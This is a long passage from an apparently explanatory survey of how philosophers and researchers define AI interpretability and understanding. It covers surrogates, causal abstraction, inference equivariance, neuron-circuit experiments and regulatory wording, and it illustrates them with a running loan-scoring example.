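Beisbart and Räz warn against relying on the feeling of understanding, which hindsight and overconfidence strongly influence. Philosophers who define understanding by abilities don't need to refer to the feeling. In the experiment with GPT-4, the model's explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate, which is a good reason to heed the warning.

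It is less clear whether people can gain these abilities by experimenting with a model. Páez writes that people can begin to understand a machine by adjusting a lever and watching the effects. But Páez also says that people who change a model's inputs and watch its outputs are not reasoning properly about what would have happened otherwise, because they generalise from a few cases without knowing how the model works.

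Räz's work on simple models suggests how these seemingly conflicting statements could both be right. In a linear model, a given change to an input has the same effect on every applicant's score. Someone who can see the lender's scores and knows the model is linear could work out the whole formula from three well-chosen applicants. But how a decision tree treats one group of applicants may reveal nothing about how it treats another. How much people learn by experimenting with a model therefore depends on what they already know about its type.

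### Useful falsehoods

Páez wants researchers to aim for understanding instead of explanation, partly because traditional accounts require explanations to be true. Páez thinks nobody can explain an opaque network's decisions in this traditional sense, but that people can reach understanding through partly false accounts. For example, a subway map gets distances and the positions of tunnels wrong, but it is easy to use and has the right lines, stations and intersections. An engineer can use Newtonian physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, even though the theory is strictly false. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such models "true enough", because they are wrong only in ways that don't matter for the purpose.

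Páez therefore recommends surrogates, provided that they fit the original model well enough, users can follow them, and their makers are open about their limits. Scientists often use deliberate simplifications, known as idealisations, and the philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that simplified explanations of AI systems work the same way.

Whether a surrogate is true enough depends on its purpose. The one fitted to the lender's decisions in an earlier section overstated the effect of a missed payment. It is still true enough for an applicant who wants to know whether income and missed payments count for or against them, but not for someone close to the borderline, who needs to know exactly how much income makes up for a missed payment.

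The neighbour's theory that the lender refuses everyone from the north district is not true enough for either of them. It resembles the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's example of someone who believes vandals burned down their house when the real cause was faulty wiring. This person surely does not understand why the house burned down. Being wrong about how much something mattered apparently undermines understanding less than being wrong about whether it mattered at all.

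However, people who draw a subway map know the real network and choose what to distort, while people who fit a surrogate to a black box often don't know where the surrogate goes wrong. Beisbart and Räz cite the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, who points out that researchers can use a false model without believing anything false, as long as they know how it is wrong. People who rely on a surrogate often can't meet this condition, which seems a better objection to surrogates than that they contain falsehoods.

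Beisbart and Räz suggest a compromise in which explanations of neural networks must be true, but people may reach a moderate understanding through simplified models. Researchers would then be able to understand something about networks before they have a true explanation. Beisbart and Räz acknowledge that the compromise fails if understanding something just means knowing its explanation, as some philosophers believe.

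### Whether complexity prevents explanation

Erasmus and colleagues reject Páez's assumption that nobody can give true explanations of neural networks. Their main example is a network that classifies the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and when a clinic used it, it agreed with experts about 90 percent of the time. Erasmus and colleagues argue that several standard philosophical accounts of explanation apply to it:

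- One can deduce a classification from the image's pixel values, the network's weights and the rule that it outputs the most probable class.
- One can describe the causal process by which signals pass from one layer of the network to the next.
- One can explain why the network is usually right by describing its training procedure and data.

None of these accounts limits how long an explanation can be. If a conclusion follows from one law, it also follows from a hundred more detailed laws that together imply the first. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity makes networks harder to understand but no less explainable. They think understanding requires both an explanation and something that depends on the person, such as the ability to grasp it. In their view, the well-known trade-off between accuracy and explainability is really between accuracy and understanding.

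Páez's case against true explanations relies partly on the randomness that engineers introduce when training networks. This randomness affects which weights a network ends up with, but once training has fixed them, anyone with enough time could trace the calculation from a mammogram to its classification. Erasmus and colleagues therefore seem to be right on this point.

Beisbart and Räz object that Erasmus and colleagues use the word "explainable" in an unusual way. Computer scientists work hard to make networks explainable, which would be odd if every network already had an explanation. People who try to interpret a network also want to understand the network itself, whereas Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as something one does to an explanation.

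The disagreement is largely about words, and it makes little difference to Miller's definition. Someone who has downloaded Kimi K3's weights has an explanation of every answer the model gives, by the standard of Erasmus and colleagues, but still doesn't understand the cause of any of them.

A more substantial disagreement is about whether the limits on understanding vary from person to person. Erasmus and colleagues emphasise that they do, since an engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist can't. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, is concerned with complexity that nobody can remove, whatever their skill or the language they use to describe the model. Both can be right, because engineers understand many small models that radiologists don't, but neither can read trillions of weights.

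Scorzato thinks this kind of complexity also makes it harder to judge whether a model is reliable. Infinitely many models fit any given set of past data, and some of them will make any prediction you choose about the next case. A good record therefore can't show that a model is reliable unless we also make assumptions about the model and the data. Those assumptions are much easier to examine for a formula with three parameters than for a large network.

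### Understanding the world through a model

Scientists often use a model to learn about something else, such as a disease. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) asks whether they can do this without fully understanding the model. She argues that the main obstacle is usually "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what they want to understand, rather than the model's opacity.

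Her first example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which needs only a checkerboard and two types of coin. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 percent of its neighbours are of the other type, and this repeats until no coin moves. The board ends up segregated, even though the rule lets coins stay in a local minority. At first, the model showed only how mild preferences could cause segregation. It could explain segregation in real cities only years later, when researchers found evidence that such preferences influence where people move. Knowing exactly how a computer runs the model would not have provided that evidence.

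Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One detects melanoma from photographs of skin. Doctors already know a lot about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer, so she thinks the network can help them understand which moles need treatment and why.

Another network, Deep Patient, uses medical records to predict which of 78 medical problems a patient will develop. It was unexpectedly bad at predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected this was because doctors often test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had a test is a poor predictor of who will develop it. Sullivan infers that the network may partly track doctors' decisions to order tests instead of the diseases themselves. She thinks researchers can use it to find possible causes of disease to investigate, but can't yet use it to explain why patients become ill.

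In the third case, researchers trained a network to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell which of two people was gay 91 percent of the time for men and 83 percent for women. The researchers thought this supported a theory that hormones before birth affect both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also relied on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan concludes that the network, though accurate, doesn't help anyone understand the origins of sexual orientation.

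The loan officer who doesn't know why missed payments lower a score by 3 points is in the opposite position to a doctor using the melanoma network. The officer's model is completely transparent, but without evidence about borrowers it doesn't explain why people default. This supports Sullivan's claim that the link matters. The example doesn't show that opacity is harmless, because people might need both a good link and a model they can understand.

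Räz and Beisbart have challenged her on this. Räz argues that people can understand how a model relates to the world only if they already know something about what it predicts in different cases. Deep Patient fits this argument, since its developers suspected a problem with routine tests only after they saw which diseases it predicted badly.

Sullivan agrees that people need to know something about a model, but thinks that what they know about its training and learn from methods such as heatmaps is often enough. She compares the remaining details to how a computer calculates factorials, which a climate scientist can ignore as long as the results are right. But a climate scientist can say what a factorial is and check the results, while nobody can describe so briefly what the melanoma network computes.

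Sullivan later argued in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that machine learning models in science work as highly idealised toy models, much like Schelling's checkerboard. She qualified her view in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, arguing that people need both stronger evidence linking the model to its target and a more transparent model when accepting a wrong conclusion carries a greater risk of harm. By this standard, a lender or a court would need a more transparent model than a scientist who is only looking for hypotheses to test.

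In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) proposes treating machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a pattern without representing what produces it. The lender's formula could be such a model. It might accurately describe which borrowers repay their loans without answering the officer's question about them.

### Whether interpretability is the real problem

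In 2020, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued that "interpretability" has no clear meaning and that researchers should worry about it less. As Beisbart and Räz describe her argument, people want interpretability to achieve other goals, such as justifying the use of a model or preventing discrimination, and they can state and pursue those goals without it. For example, without knowing how a lender's model works, a regulator could compare how often the lender refuses people from different groups with similar repayment records. A hospital could likewise test whether patients do better when doctors use a model.

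In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a similar approach to medicine. Grote considers opacity a problem if it makes it harder to ensure that a model works well in new settings, or harder for clinicians and machines to make good decisions together. Making the model interpretable is only one of several possible solutions.

Beisbart and Räz reply that interpretability may be useful for many purposes, as money is. People can list everything they want to buy without mentioning money, but they would still be wrong to stop earning it. They add that interpretability might be valuable for its own sake.

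Doshi-Velez and Kim's point that people can't fully specify some goals suggests a more serious problem with Krishnan's advice. A regulator can test for the kinds of discrimination it has thought of but may miss others, just as a hospital would have had little reason to test how the pneumonia model treated asthma. Krishnan's advice works best when people can list their goals in advance, and in those cases they may not need interpretability.

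Krishnan's criticism of the word itself is stronger, since authors have used "interpretability" for so many different things. Räz accepts that it covers many things but denies that this makes it ill-defined. Mathematicians prove different theorems by different methods and can still check whether each proof works. Researchers can likewise explain clearly what they understand about a particular model. Krishnan could reply that they should then say what they understand and drop the word.

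### How simple models differ

Räz supports this view by comparing linear models with decision trees, which many researchers consider highly interpretable. People grasp a linear model through its formula, in which each input adds separately to the total. They grasp a decision tree by seeing how it divides cases into groups and which output it gives each group.

We can write the lender's rule in either form. For applicants with no more than two missed payments, the formula gives the same decisions as a tree that first asks how many payments the applicant has missed and then checks their income:

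| Missed payments | Minimum income for approval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 35,000 |
| 2 | 50,000 |

The refused applicant can read the required income of 50,000 directly from the tree, but would have to rearrange the formula to find it. The formula shows that every missed payment has the same effect, while someone with the tree has to compare its rows to see that each missed payment raises the minimum income by 15,000. Both versions give the same decisions, but which is easier to understand depends on what the person wants to know.

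Räz identifies four things that tend to make a model less interpretable: more inputs, greater size, more complicated effects of single inputs, and more interaction between inputs. For instance, missed payments and income would interact if the lender penalised missed payments more heavily for people with low incomes. Nobody could then say how much a missed payment matters without knowing the person's income.

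A designer may have to accept more of one kind of complexity to get less of another. Generalised additive models let each input have almost any smooth effect but normally allow no interactions, so people can plot each effect separately. Multivariate adaptive regression splines allow some interactions but build them from simpler pieces. Räz doubts that any single scale could rank all such models. If Räz is right, Miller's "degree" of understanding can't be one number that applies to a model for every purpose.

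Researchers can still rank models for a particular task. In the experiment by Friedler and colleagues, people were better at working through decision trees by hand than through logistic regressions, though the order might differ for another task.

However, the variety that Räz describes doesn't prove that interpretability is several concepts. In Räz's comparison, "proof" is a single concept even though mathematicians have many ways to prove things. Beisbart and Räz suggest that interpretability might be about objectual understanding, as Páez also proposes. This would be a single concept covering answers to many kinds of question about a model, only some of which are requests for an explanation.

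### New words for what models represent

In all of these examples, people already have words for what the model uses, such as "income" and "missed payments". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will often lack such words. (Been Kim also co-wrote the prediction definition.) They assume that people and AI systems divide up the world differently, so that each has concepts the other lacks. They conclude that people need to invent new words, both to refer to a machine's concepts and to teach it human ones.

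One of their examples comes from Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game that included a move top players found very surprising. AlphaGo may have been using a general idea that no human player had thought of, and Hewitt and colleagues say that nobody has yet understood it. Researchers have had more success in chess. In 2023, Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters, so people can apparently learn at least some machine concepts.

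A familiar word can also mislead people about a machine. In 2017, OpenAI found that the activity of a single unit in a network corresponded fairly well to whether a text was positive or negative, and called the unit a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think a new word would have reminded researchers that the network's concept probably differs from the human one. Similarly, a researcher who labels the unit in the imagined translation model "doctor" might not think to check for other interpretations.

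Hewitt and colleagues tested their idea by adding new words to a language model. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and they trained only the lists for the new words. One new word let users control the length of the model's responses, and another made the responses more varied. A third stood for what the model treats as a good response, so that people could use the word in a prompt and study the results.

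Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any new concept with existing words, but think the descriptions would often be too long to use. Without the word "house", for example, people would have to describe one every time and couldn't form words such as "houseboat". Hewitt and colleagues also expect AI systems' concepts to become less like ours once the systems outperform people, because such systems will rely on ideas that people don't have. This is their reply to the objection that the concepts will become more like ours as the systems improve.

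The experiments with imaginary aliens, which Kim also worked on, are some evidence against introducing new words, because giving conditions names slowed participants down. But those participants used each name only briefly, whereas chess players use words like "fork" and "pin" for years. New words will probably be more useful to people who work with a model every day than to an applicant who deals with the lender once.

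A new word also doesn't guarantee understanding, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a network that has found a pattern in people's spending that has no name, so the lender's staff call it "glim". An applicant who is told that the network refused them because of high glim knows the true cause but can't act on it. An officer who has studied hundreds of examples might learn to recognise glim and predict the network's decisions. But the officer still wouldn't know why people with high glim fail to repay their loans, just as the other officer didn't know why the formula deducted 3 points for a missed payment.

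## Formal definitions and the return of cause, 2020 to 2026

Miller and, separately, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo defined interpretability in words. From 2021, other researchers tried to state it as a mathematical condition. The first versions compared only the outputs of a person and a model, which made them forms of the prediction definition. But a person can match a model's outputs by luck or for the wrong reasons. To exclude such cases, researchers had to ask what happens when an input or an internal step changes, so they returned to questions about causes.

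### Agreement within a tolerance

A person and a model both take in information and produce an output. Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, call a model δ-interpretable by a person on a given input if their outputs are close enough:

distance(person's output, model's output) < δ

The degree, u, is the share of inputs for which this is true. The neighbour's postcode rule matched 95 of the lender's 100 past decisions, so u is 0.95. With numerical outputs, u depends on the tolerance, δ. Someone who estimates applicants' scores in their head might be off by less than half a point in 60 cases out of 100, and by less than two points in 90. The lender's model is then interpretable to this person to degree 0.6 if δ is 0.5, or 0.9 if δ is 2.

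Pan and Zhang also give a stricter version for models whose intermediate results are visible. Each of these results must match a result in the person's own process, in the same order, though the person may take extra steps. The neighbour fails this test completely, because the postcode rule never produces a score.

The employee from an earlier section also fails the stricter version. This employee thought the lender took off 6 points for each missed payment, when a fault was making the system count each one twice. For someone with one missed payment, the system's intermediate count is 2, which appears nowhere in the employee's reasoning. But this depends on which results people can see, and the employee passes if the system reveals only the score and the decision.

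The definition is hard to apply because nobody can write down how a person thinks. As Pan and Zhang point out, someone may recognise a handwritten 4 as two crossing strokes, or as a stroke and a plus sign, or just know at once that it is a 4. They therefore train a neural network one layer at a time, show a user what each unit responds to, and keep the units the user finds meaningful, rather than testing models against their definition directly. This method relies on people's impressions, which have often been a poor guide to whether they understand a model.

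Pan and Zhang write that two systems with different outputs on an input can't understand each other. By that standard, a doctor who disagrees with the pneumonia model about the risk to patients with asthma doesn't understand it, even if the doctor knows exactly why it rates their risk as low. The definition works better if the person's output is a prediction of the model's output, as in forward simulation.

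### Inference equivariance

A model may also use inputs and outputs that mean nothing to the person until someone translates them. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero and colleagues make translation part of the definition. Let m be the model, h the user's own way of reaching an answer, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable to that user through that translation if

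τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

Barbiero and colleagues define a condition called inference equivariance, under which two procedures give the same result. In the first, the model processes the input and someone translates its output. In the second, someone translates the input and the user works out the answer from it.

In one example, a model classifies simple objects, such as digits, using two features, X₁ and X₂. At first the user doesn't know what the features or the output Y represent. The user then tries translating X₁ as "one", X₂ as "red" and Y as "even".

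| X₁ | X₂ | Y | In the user's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | not one, red: even |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | not one, not red: even |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | one, not red: not even |

In the second row, the model turns (0, 0) into 1, which translates as "even". Alternatively, the user can translate (0, 0) as "not one, not red", conclude that the digit is zero (if zero and one are the only digits), and answer "even". The two routes also agree for the other rows.

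However, two yes-or-no features allow four inputs, and the table has only three. It leaves out a red digit one. Suppose a second user thinks Y means "zero or red". This user also gets all three rows right, but would expect an output of 1 for the missing input, while the first user would expect 0. The table can't show which user is right, so it matters that the definition says "every input".

Barbiero and colleagues draw four consequences from the definition:

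- Any function is interpretable in principle, because one only has to find a suitable τ and h.
- Interpretability has degrees. If the equation is true for only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable.
- Checking every input one by one is usually impossible. The 10 by 10 pixel pictures discussed earlier, for example, have 2¹⁰⁰ versions.
- Some translations don't work. For instance, translating both X₁ = 0 and X₁ = 1 as "one" would make the two routes disagree.

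Under the first consequence, the definition covers the earlier case of someone who predicts Kimi K3 by running a second copy of it, because the copy can serve as h. Barbiero and colleagues accept that a function can be interpretable in their sense without being easy for every user to understand.

The fourth consequence is serious because several translations can work equally well. Suppose a model has a unit labelled "unum", Latin for "one", that is active for zeros, and another labelled "nulla" that is active for ones. Translating "unum" as "zero" and "nulla" as "one" makes the two routes agree for every input. The user then predicts the model perfectly, but anyone who trusted the labels would be wrong about what each unit responds to. Barbiero and colleagues say choosing between such translations requires further information.

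### How many checks are enough

To make checking practical, Barbiero and colleagues replace the raw inputs with a smaller set of concepts, such as "red" or "one". The concepts, C, must keep all the information that matters for the output, Y. For any input Xⱼ that is not itself one of the concepts, this means

I(Y; Xⱼ | C) = 0

Once you know the concepts, a pixel's value gives you no more information about the output. Under their theorem, a user can verify inference equivariance in fewer than exp(D) steps, where D is the number of inputs, if and only if such concepts exist, there are fewer of them than inputs, and their translation is sound. A translation is sound if the original word and the translated word apply to the same objects.

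The proof counts the combinations of concept values a user has to check, which is at most 2ᴷ for K yes-or-no concepts. If a model reads 100 binary pixels but its output depends only on whether the picture shows the digit 1 and whether it is red, a user has 4 combinations to check instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

But the theorem also allows a trivial case in which the only concept is "the lender approves". This concept keeps all the information that matters for the lender's decision, and there are fewer concepts than inputs. The user then has two combinations to check: if the lender approves, the output is "approve", and if it doesn't, the output is "refuse". Someone who passes this test may know nothing about the lender, because they can't tell which applicants the concept applies to.

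So users must also be able to recognise the concepts in the inputs, and the theorem doesn't count the checks needed for that. Someone must then establish that nothing besides these concepts affects the output. For an ordinary network that reads pixels, this is again a claim about all 2¹⁰⁰ pictures. The theorem is more useful for models whose designers force all information to pass through a layer of named concepts. Barbiero and colleagues recommend models of roughly this kind, called concept bottleneck models.

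### Whether this covers Miller's definition

In an appendix, Barbiero and colleagues argue that inference equivariance covers Miller's definition as well as the prediction definition. They reason that the concepts and the model's parameters together include all the direct causes of the output, so a user who can verify how the output depends on them understands how the causes relate to the decision.

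The postcode rule is a good test. The table gives four applicants who all earn 35,000.

| Missed payments | District | Lender | Postcode rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | south | 7, approve | approve |
| 2 | north | 1, refuse | refuse |
| 0 | north | 7, approve | refuse |
| 2 | south | 1, refuse | approve |

Nearly all the past cases were like the first two rows, so the neighbour seemed to understand the lender. But the definition covers all four rows, and the rule fails on the last two. Anyone who can predict every output can also compare cases to find what changes the output. The phrase "every input" therefore captures much of what Miller meant by "cause", even though the equation doesn't mention causes.

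Allowing degrees of interpretability brings the problem back, because a high degree of inference equivariance is compatible with being entirely wrong about the cause. The neighbour's rule is right in 95 percent of past cases but in only half the rows of this table, and the definition doesn't specify which inputs to count.

Emphasizing direct causes also means explaining the refusal by the score of 1, because the lender's decision depends directly on the score, and once you know the score, the missed payments add no information. That explanation is of little use to an applicant who wants to know what to do differently.

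Another difficulty is that inputs can affect one another. Suppose our applicant, who missed two payments, would have missed only one with an income of 45,000. If we change only the income, the lender's score is 9 − 6 = 3 and the answer is still "refuse". If we ask what would have happened with the higher income, the score is 9 − 3 = 6 and the answer is "approve". Someone could know the lender's output for every input and still not know which answer is right, because that depends on how the applicant's income affects missed payments, which the formula does not include.

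Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, deal with this by adding a causal model of the concepts themselves. They then measure how likely a change is to be enough to alter the output, which they call its probability of sufficiency. For the lender, one such probability is

P(approved if we set missed payments to 0 | refused, with missed payments)

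Suppose ten applicants with missed payments were refused, and seven of them earn at least 20,000. If the change wouldn't affect their incomes, this probability is 0.7. For our applicant, whose income we know, it is 1.

Bjøru and colleagues also warn against confusing a prediction with the thing it predicts. The pixels of a photograph cause a classifier to output "smiling", but they didn't cause the person to smile.

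Finally, inference equivariance does not cover the steps inside a model. The employee who believed in the 6-point penalty correctly predicted the system's output for every possible applicant, so by this definition the faulty system was completely interpretable to the employee. Barbiero and colleagues could answer that the model's parameters belong among the causes, and that the employee would fail if asked what happens when each payment counts once instead of twice. That reply is fair, but applying it to Kimi K3 would mean asking users about trillions of parameters.

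Which input caused an output sometimes also depends on the steps in between. In Miller's example of the locked car, we can know that either the key or the remote control opens the door without knowing which of them opened it this time.

### Testing an account of the steps inside

In their 2020 survey, Moraffah and colleagues extended questions about what would happen if something were different from a model's inputs to its components. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to answer such questions by finding out how a network's internal parts produce its outputs. They use "interpretability" to name this work as well as a property of a model. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) describe the result of the work as an understandable algorithm that faithfully simplifies the network.

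Researchers, like the owner of Kimi K3's weights, have all the low-level causal facts about a network but no account of it that people can follow. Geiger and colleagues compare this with studying the mind, where one can describe brain chemistry or behaviour but may learn more from a level in between.

A high-level account of a network might be plausible but unconnected to what the network does. Causal abstraction is a way to test such an account. Researchers match each step in the account to some part of the network, change that part, and check whether the output changes as the account predicts. In an interchange intervention, they replace the part's value with the value it has when the network processes a different input. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a survey, credits Geiger with first using causal abstraction to interpret AI models.

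Suppose the lender trains a network to imitate its formula, and a researcher thinks the network works in two steps. First it calculates a penalty of 3 points for each missed payment, which the researcher believes a certain group of units represents. Then it subtracts the penalty from the points for income and compares the result with 4. The researcher runs the network on two applicants:

| Applicant | Income points | Penalty | Score | Output |
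|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 35,000, two missed payments | 7 | 6 | 1 | refuse |
| B: 15,000, one missed payment | 3 | 3 | 0 | refuse |
| A with B's penalty | 7 | 3 | 4 | approve (predicted) |

The researcher then runs the network on A again, but gives the group of units the values they had for B. If the account is right, the network should now approve the loan, even though it refused both real applicants. If the units instead represent the whole score, copying them would give A a score of 0 and the network would still refuse. A correct prediction is therefore good evidence for the account, though one swap is not enough. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the account's prediction.

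This kind of test would have exposed the employee's mistake. Suppose an applicant earns 35,000 and has missed one payment, which the faulty system counts as two. An engineer changes the count inside the system to 1. By the employee's account, one missed payment takes off 6 points, so the score should be 7 − 6 = 1 and the output "refuse". In fact the system takes off only 3 points, so the score is 4 and the output is "approve".

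Geiger and colleagues show that methods such as LIME also fit the framework of causal abstraction. These methods compare an account with the model only at the input and the output, so they test a chain of two variables with no steps in between. On this view, the prediction definition is the simplest case of causal abstraction, and each step added to an account is one more claim to test.

In Miller's examples the cause is in the input, but here it is inside the network. An engineer repairing the lender's system needs to know about the count. An applicant can't change anything inside the network, so they would still rather hear about the missed payments.

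### Changing the right thing

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a recent demonstration involving neurons, the individual units of a network. The company Goodfire gave the language model Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* that requires getting from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. The model answered "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 24 percent. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 91 percent.

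So the group affects the answer, but this doesn't show what the group represents. In a separate experiment, Yavuz chose 12 neurons in a smaller model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other questions about capitals also changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question.

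The lender's threshold works the same way. Setting it to zero would change many decisions, but copying it from one applicant to another would change none, because it is always 4. Every decision depends on the threshold, but it contains no information about any applicant. Likewise, the neurons may have been something the model always needs rather than a representation of Paris.

A test that checks only whether changing a part changes the output can show that the part is in use, but not whether people have interpreted it correctly. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses such a test to separate models with interpretability built in from those that people explain afterwards. In the first kind, changing an interpretable component directly alters the output. Gao and colleagues also note that experiments on trained models tend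 to produce many small findings that are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

### Whether there is only one account

If several different accounts pass every test, it is unclear which of them a person must know to understand the cause. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this with networks small enough to check every possibility. One of their examples was a network that computes XOR, a function whose output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to calculate it:

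| a | b | a or b | both | only a | only b | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network can check whether exactly one of a and b is true by different methods. For example, one method computes "a or b" and "a and b", and outputs 1 if "a or b" is true and "a and b" is false. Another computes "only a" and "only b", and outputs 1 if either is true. The outputs are identical, so they can't show which method the network uses, but looking inside it might.

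Méloux and colleagues found more than one explanation of how a small neural network computed XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Two candidate algorithms both matched it with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, each in more than one place. The researchers also started from the network and looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that can do the task by themselves. Many circuits computed XOR perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations.

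The network may compute all these intermediate values at once, in different units, which would make several accounts true. But then nobody could call any one of them the algorithm the network uses. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept this and require only that an account help people predict or control the network. If people need a single account to feel that they understand, researchers will need stricter criteria.

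These were toy networks, and Yavuz looked for something similar in three language models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The questions again had two steps, such as getting from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and replaced their values with the ones they had when the model was given only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the answer to the first step, such as "Simba", to the correct final answer. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

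Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons and found that the full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, as few as 4, 7 or 8 neurons were enough, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. This was more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13), but Yavuz chose the cutoff between lower and higher confidence after seeing some of the results.

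Two separate sets of neurons can each change the answer, just as the refused loan had more than one cause. A sentence like "these 18 neurons are the cause" can therefore be wrong in the same way as "the missed payments are the cause", because both imply that there was only one. The result doesn't show that the experiments are unreliable.

The experiment also doesn't support a full account of the two steps. If the neurons represent the middle step, replacing "Simba" with another character should produce a new final answer about that character. In this experiment, the model only gave the answer to the easier question. Copying values from an unrelated question also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect was disruption.

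Other results are harder to explain as several causes of one decision. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) concludes that evidence from circuits doesn't hold up when researchers make different but defensible choices of method. The paper also tested whether the different circuits were equivalent descriptions of one mechanism, and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. People who rely on different circuits may therefore predict different behavior from the same network.

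### Whether a universal definition is possible

In a 2023 textbook, Kevin Murphy wrote that "there is no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be". Barbiero and colleagues say people reach this conclusion because interpretability depends on the user and the task. They reply that a mathematical definition can include the user, as theirs does with h.

In 1953, Alfred Tarski and colleagues gave an exact definition of interpretability for logical theories. One theory is interpretable in another if some translation turns every theorem of the first into a theorem of the second. Barbiero and colleagues took the idea of translation from this definition.

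However, their own definition grew from one condition to four in less than a year. In 2025, it required only inference equivariance. By January 2026, it also required that the model discard irrelevant information, that its concepts mean the same thing in the model as they do to the user, and that the model have a form the user can reason about.

The last condition depends heavily on the user. Suppose a student can reason only by adding up points for each input and comparing the total with a threshold. No such rule computes XOR, because if either input alone adds enough points to cross the threshold, both together must cross it too, but the output should then be 0. The student therefore can't reproduce an XOR model, while a researcher who can handle a correction for the case where both inputs are 1 can do so easily. This difference in how interpretable the model is to each user can be expressed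 exactly in mathematics.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, June 2026) reduced the conditions to three. The model's concepts must match the user's, its output must depend only on those concepts, and it must combine them in ways the user can follow. Predicting the output is no longer a condition, and the paper lists it among the things a user may want to do with a model.

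The condition about dependence is causal, although it isn't described that way. If a model classifies an object as an apple because the object is small and round, changing the background must not change the model's answer. The lender's formula meets this condition, but a lender that secretly used postcodes would not, even if applicants could predict its decisions well.

Barbiero and colleagues report that language models built to satisfy their conditions perform as well as equivalent ordinary ones. They criticise circuits and causal abstraction because these describe only part of a network's calculation and do not restrict what other information the network uses. That is a reason to build new models differently, but someone repairing an existing network can't choose its design and may need only a correct account of one part.

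The three conditions apply to users with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. Barbiero and colleagues say that different assumptions about users would lead to different theories of interpretability, just as changing Euclid's postulates leads to different geometries. They also don't know whether their three conditions are complete. This seems to concede much of Murphy's point, since they offer a general method for writing definitions, and the 2025 paper had already called its own definition "not universal".

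Their method does make disagreements easier to locate. Once people agree on the conditions, they can often check by calculation whether a model meets them. But researchers still have to study loan applicants to find out which concepts they share and how long a rule they can follow.

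## The wording of standards and law, 2021 to 2026

Standards bodies and lawmakers use many of the researchers' words but stress different parts of the definitions. Standards mostly concern what a person should understand, while European law gives more weight to the decision and the person it affects. Knowing the cause of an output would be enough to satisfy some of these texts, and others could be satisfied even if a person neither knows the cause nor can predict the output.

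### What an output means to a person

In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST, Broniatowski (2021) argues that interpretation and explanation are separate mental processes. An explanation describes how a model produced its output. An interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and to the goals, values and background knowledge of the person interpreting it. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's computer detected irregular fuel flow. The driver's interpretation is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

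The distinction draws on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory in which people form several mental representations of the same information at once. The verbatim representation keeps details such as exact numbers, while the others, called gists, keep only the meaning, with varying precision. People prefer to decide using the least precise representation that still distinguishes between their options.

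The simplest gists are categories, such as "some" and "none". If two options fall into the same category, people compare them by order, as "more" or "less", and use exact figures only if order doesn't distinguish them. For the refused applicant, who earns 35,000 and has missed two payments, the verbatim representation is a score of 1 against a threshold of 4. A gist might be "too risky for this lender". People then use their values, held in long-term memory, to judge whether that gist is good or bad.

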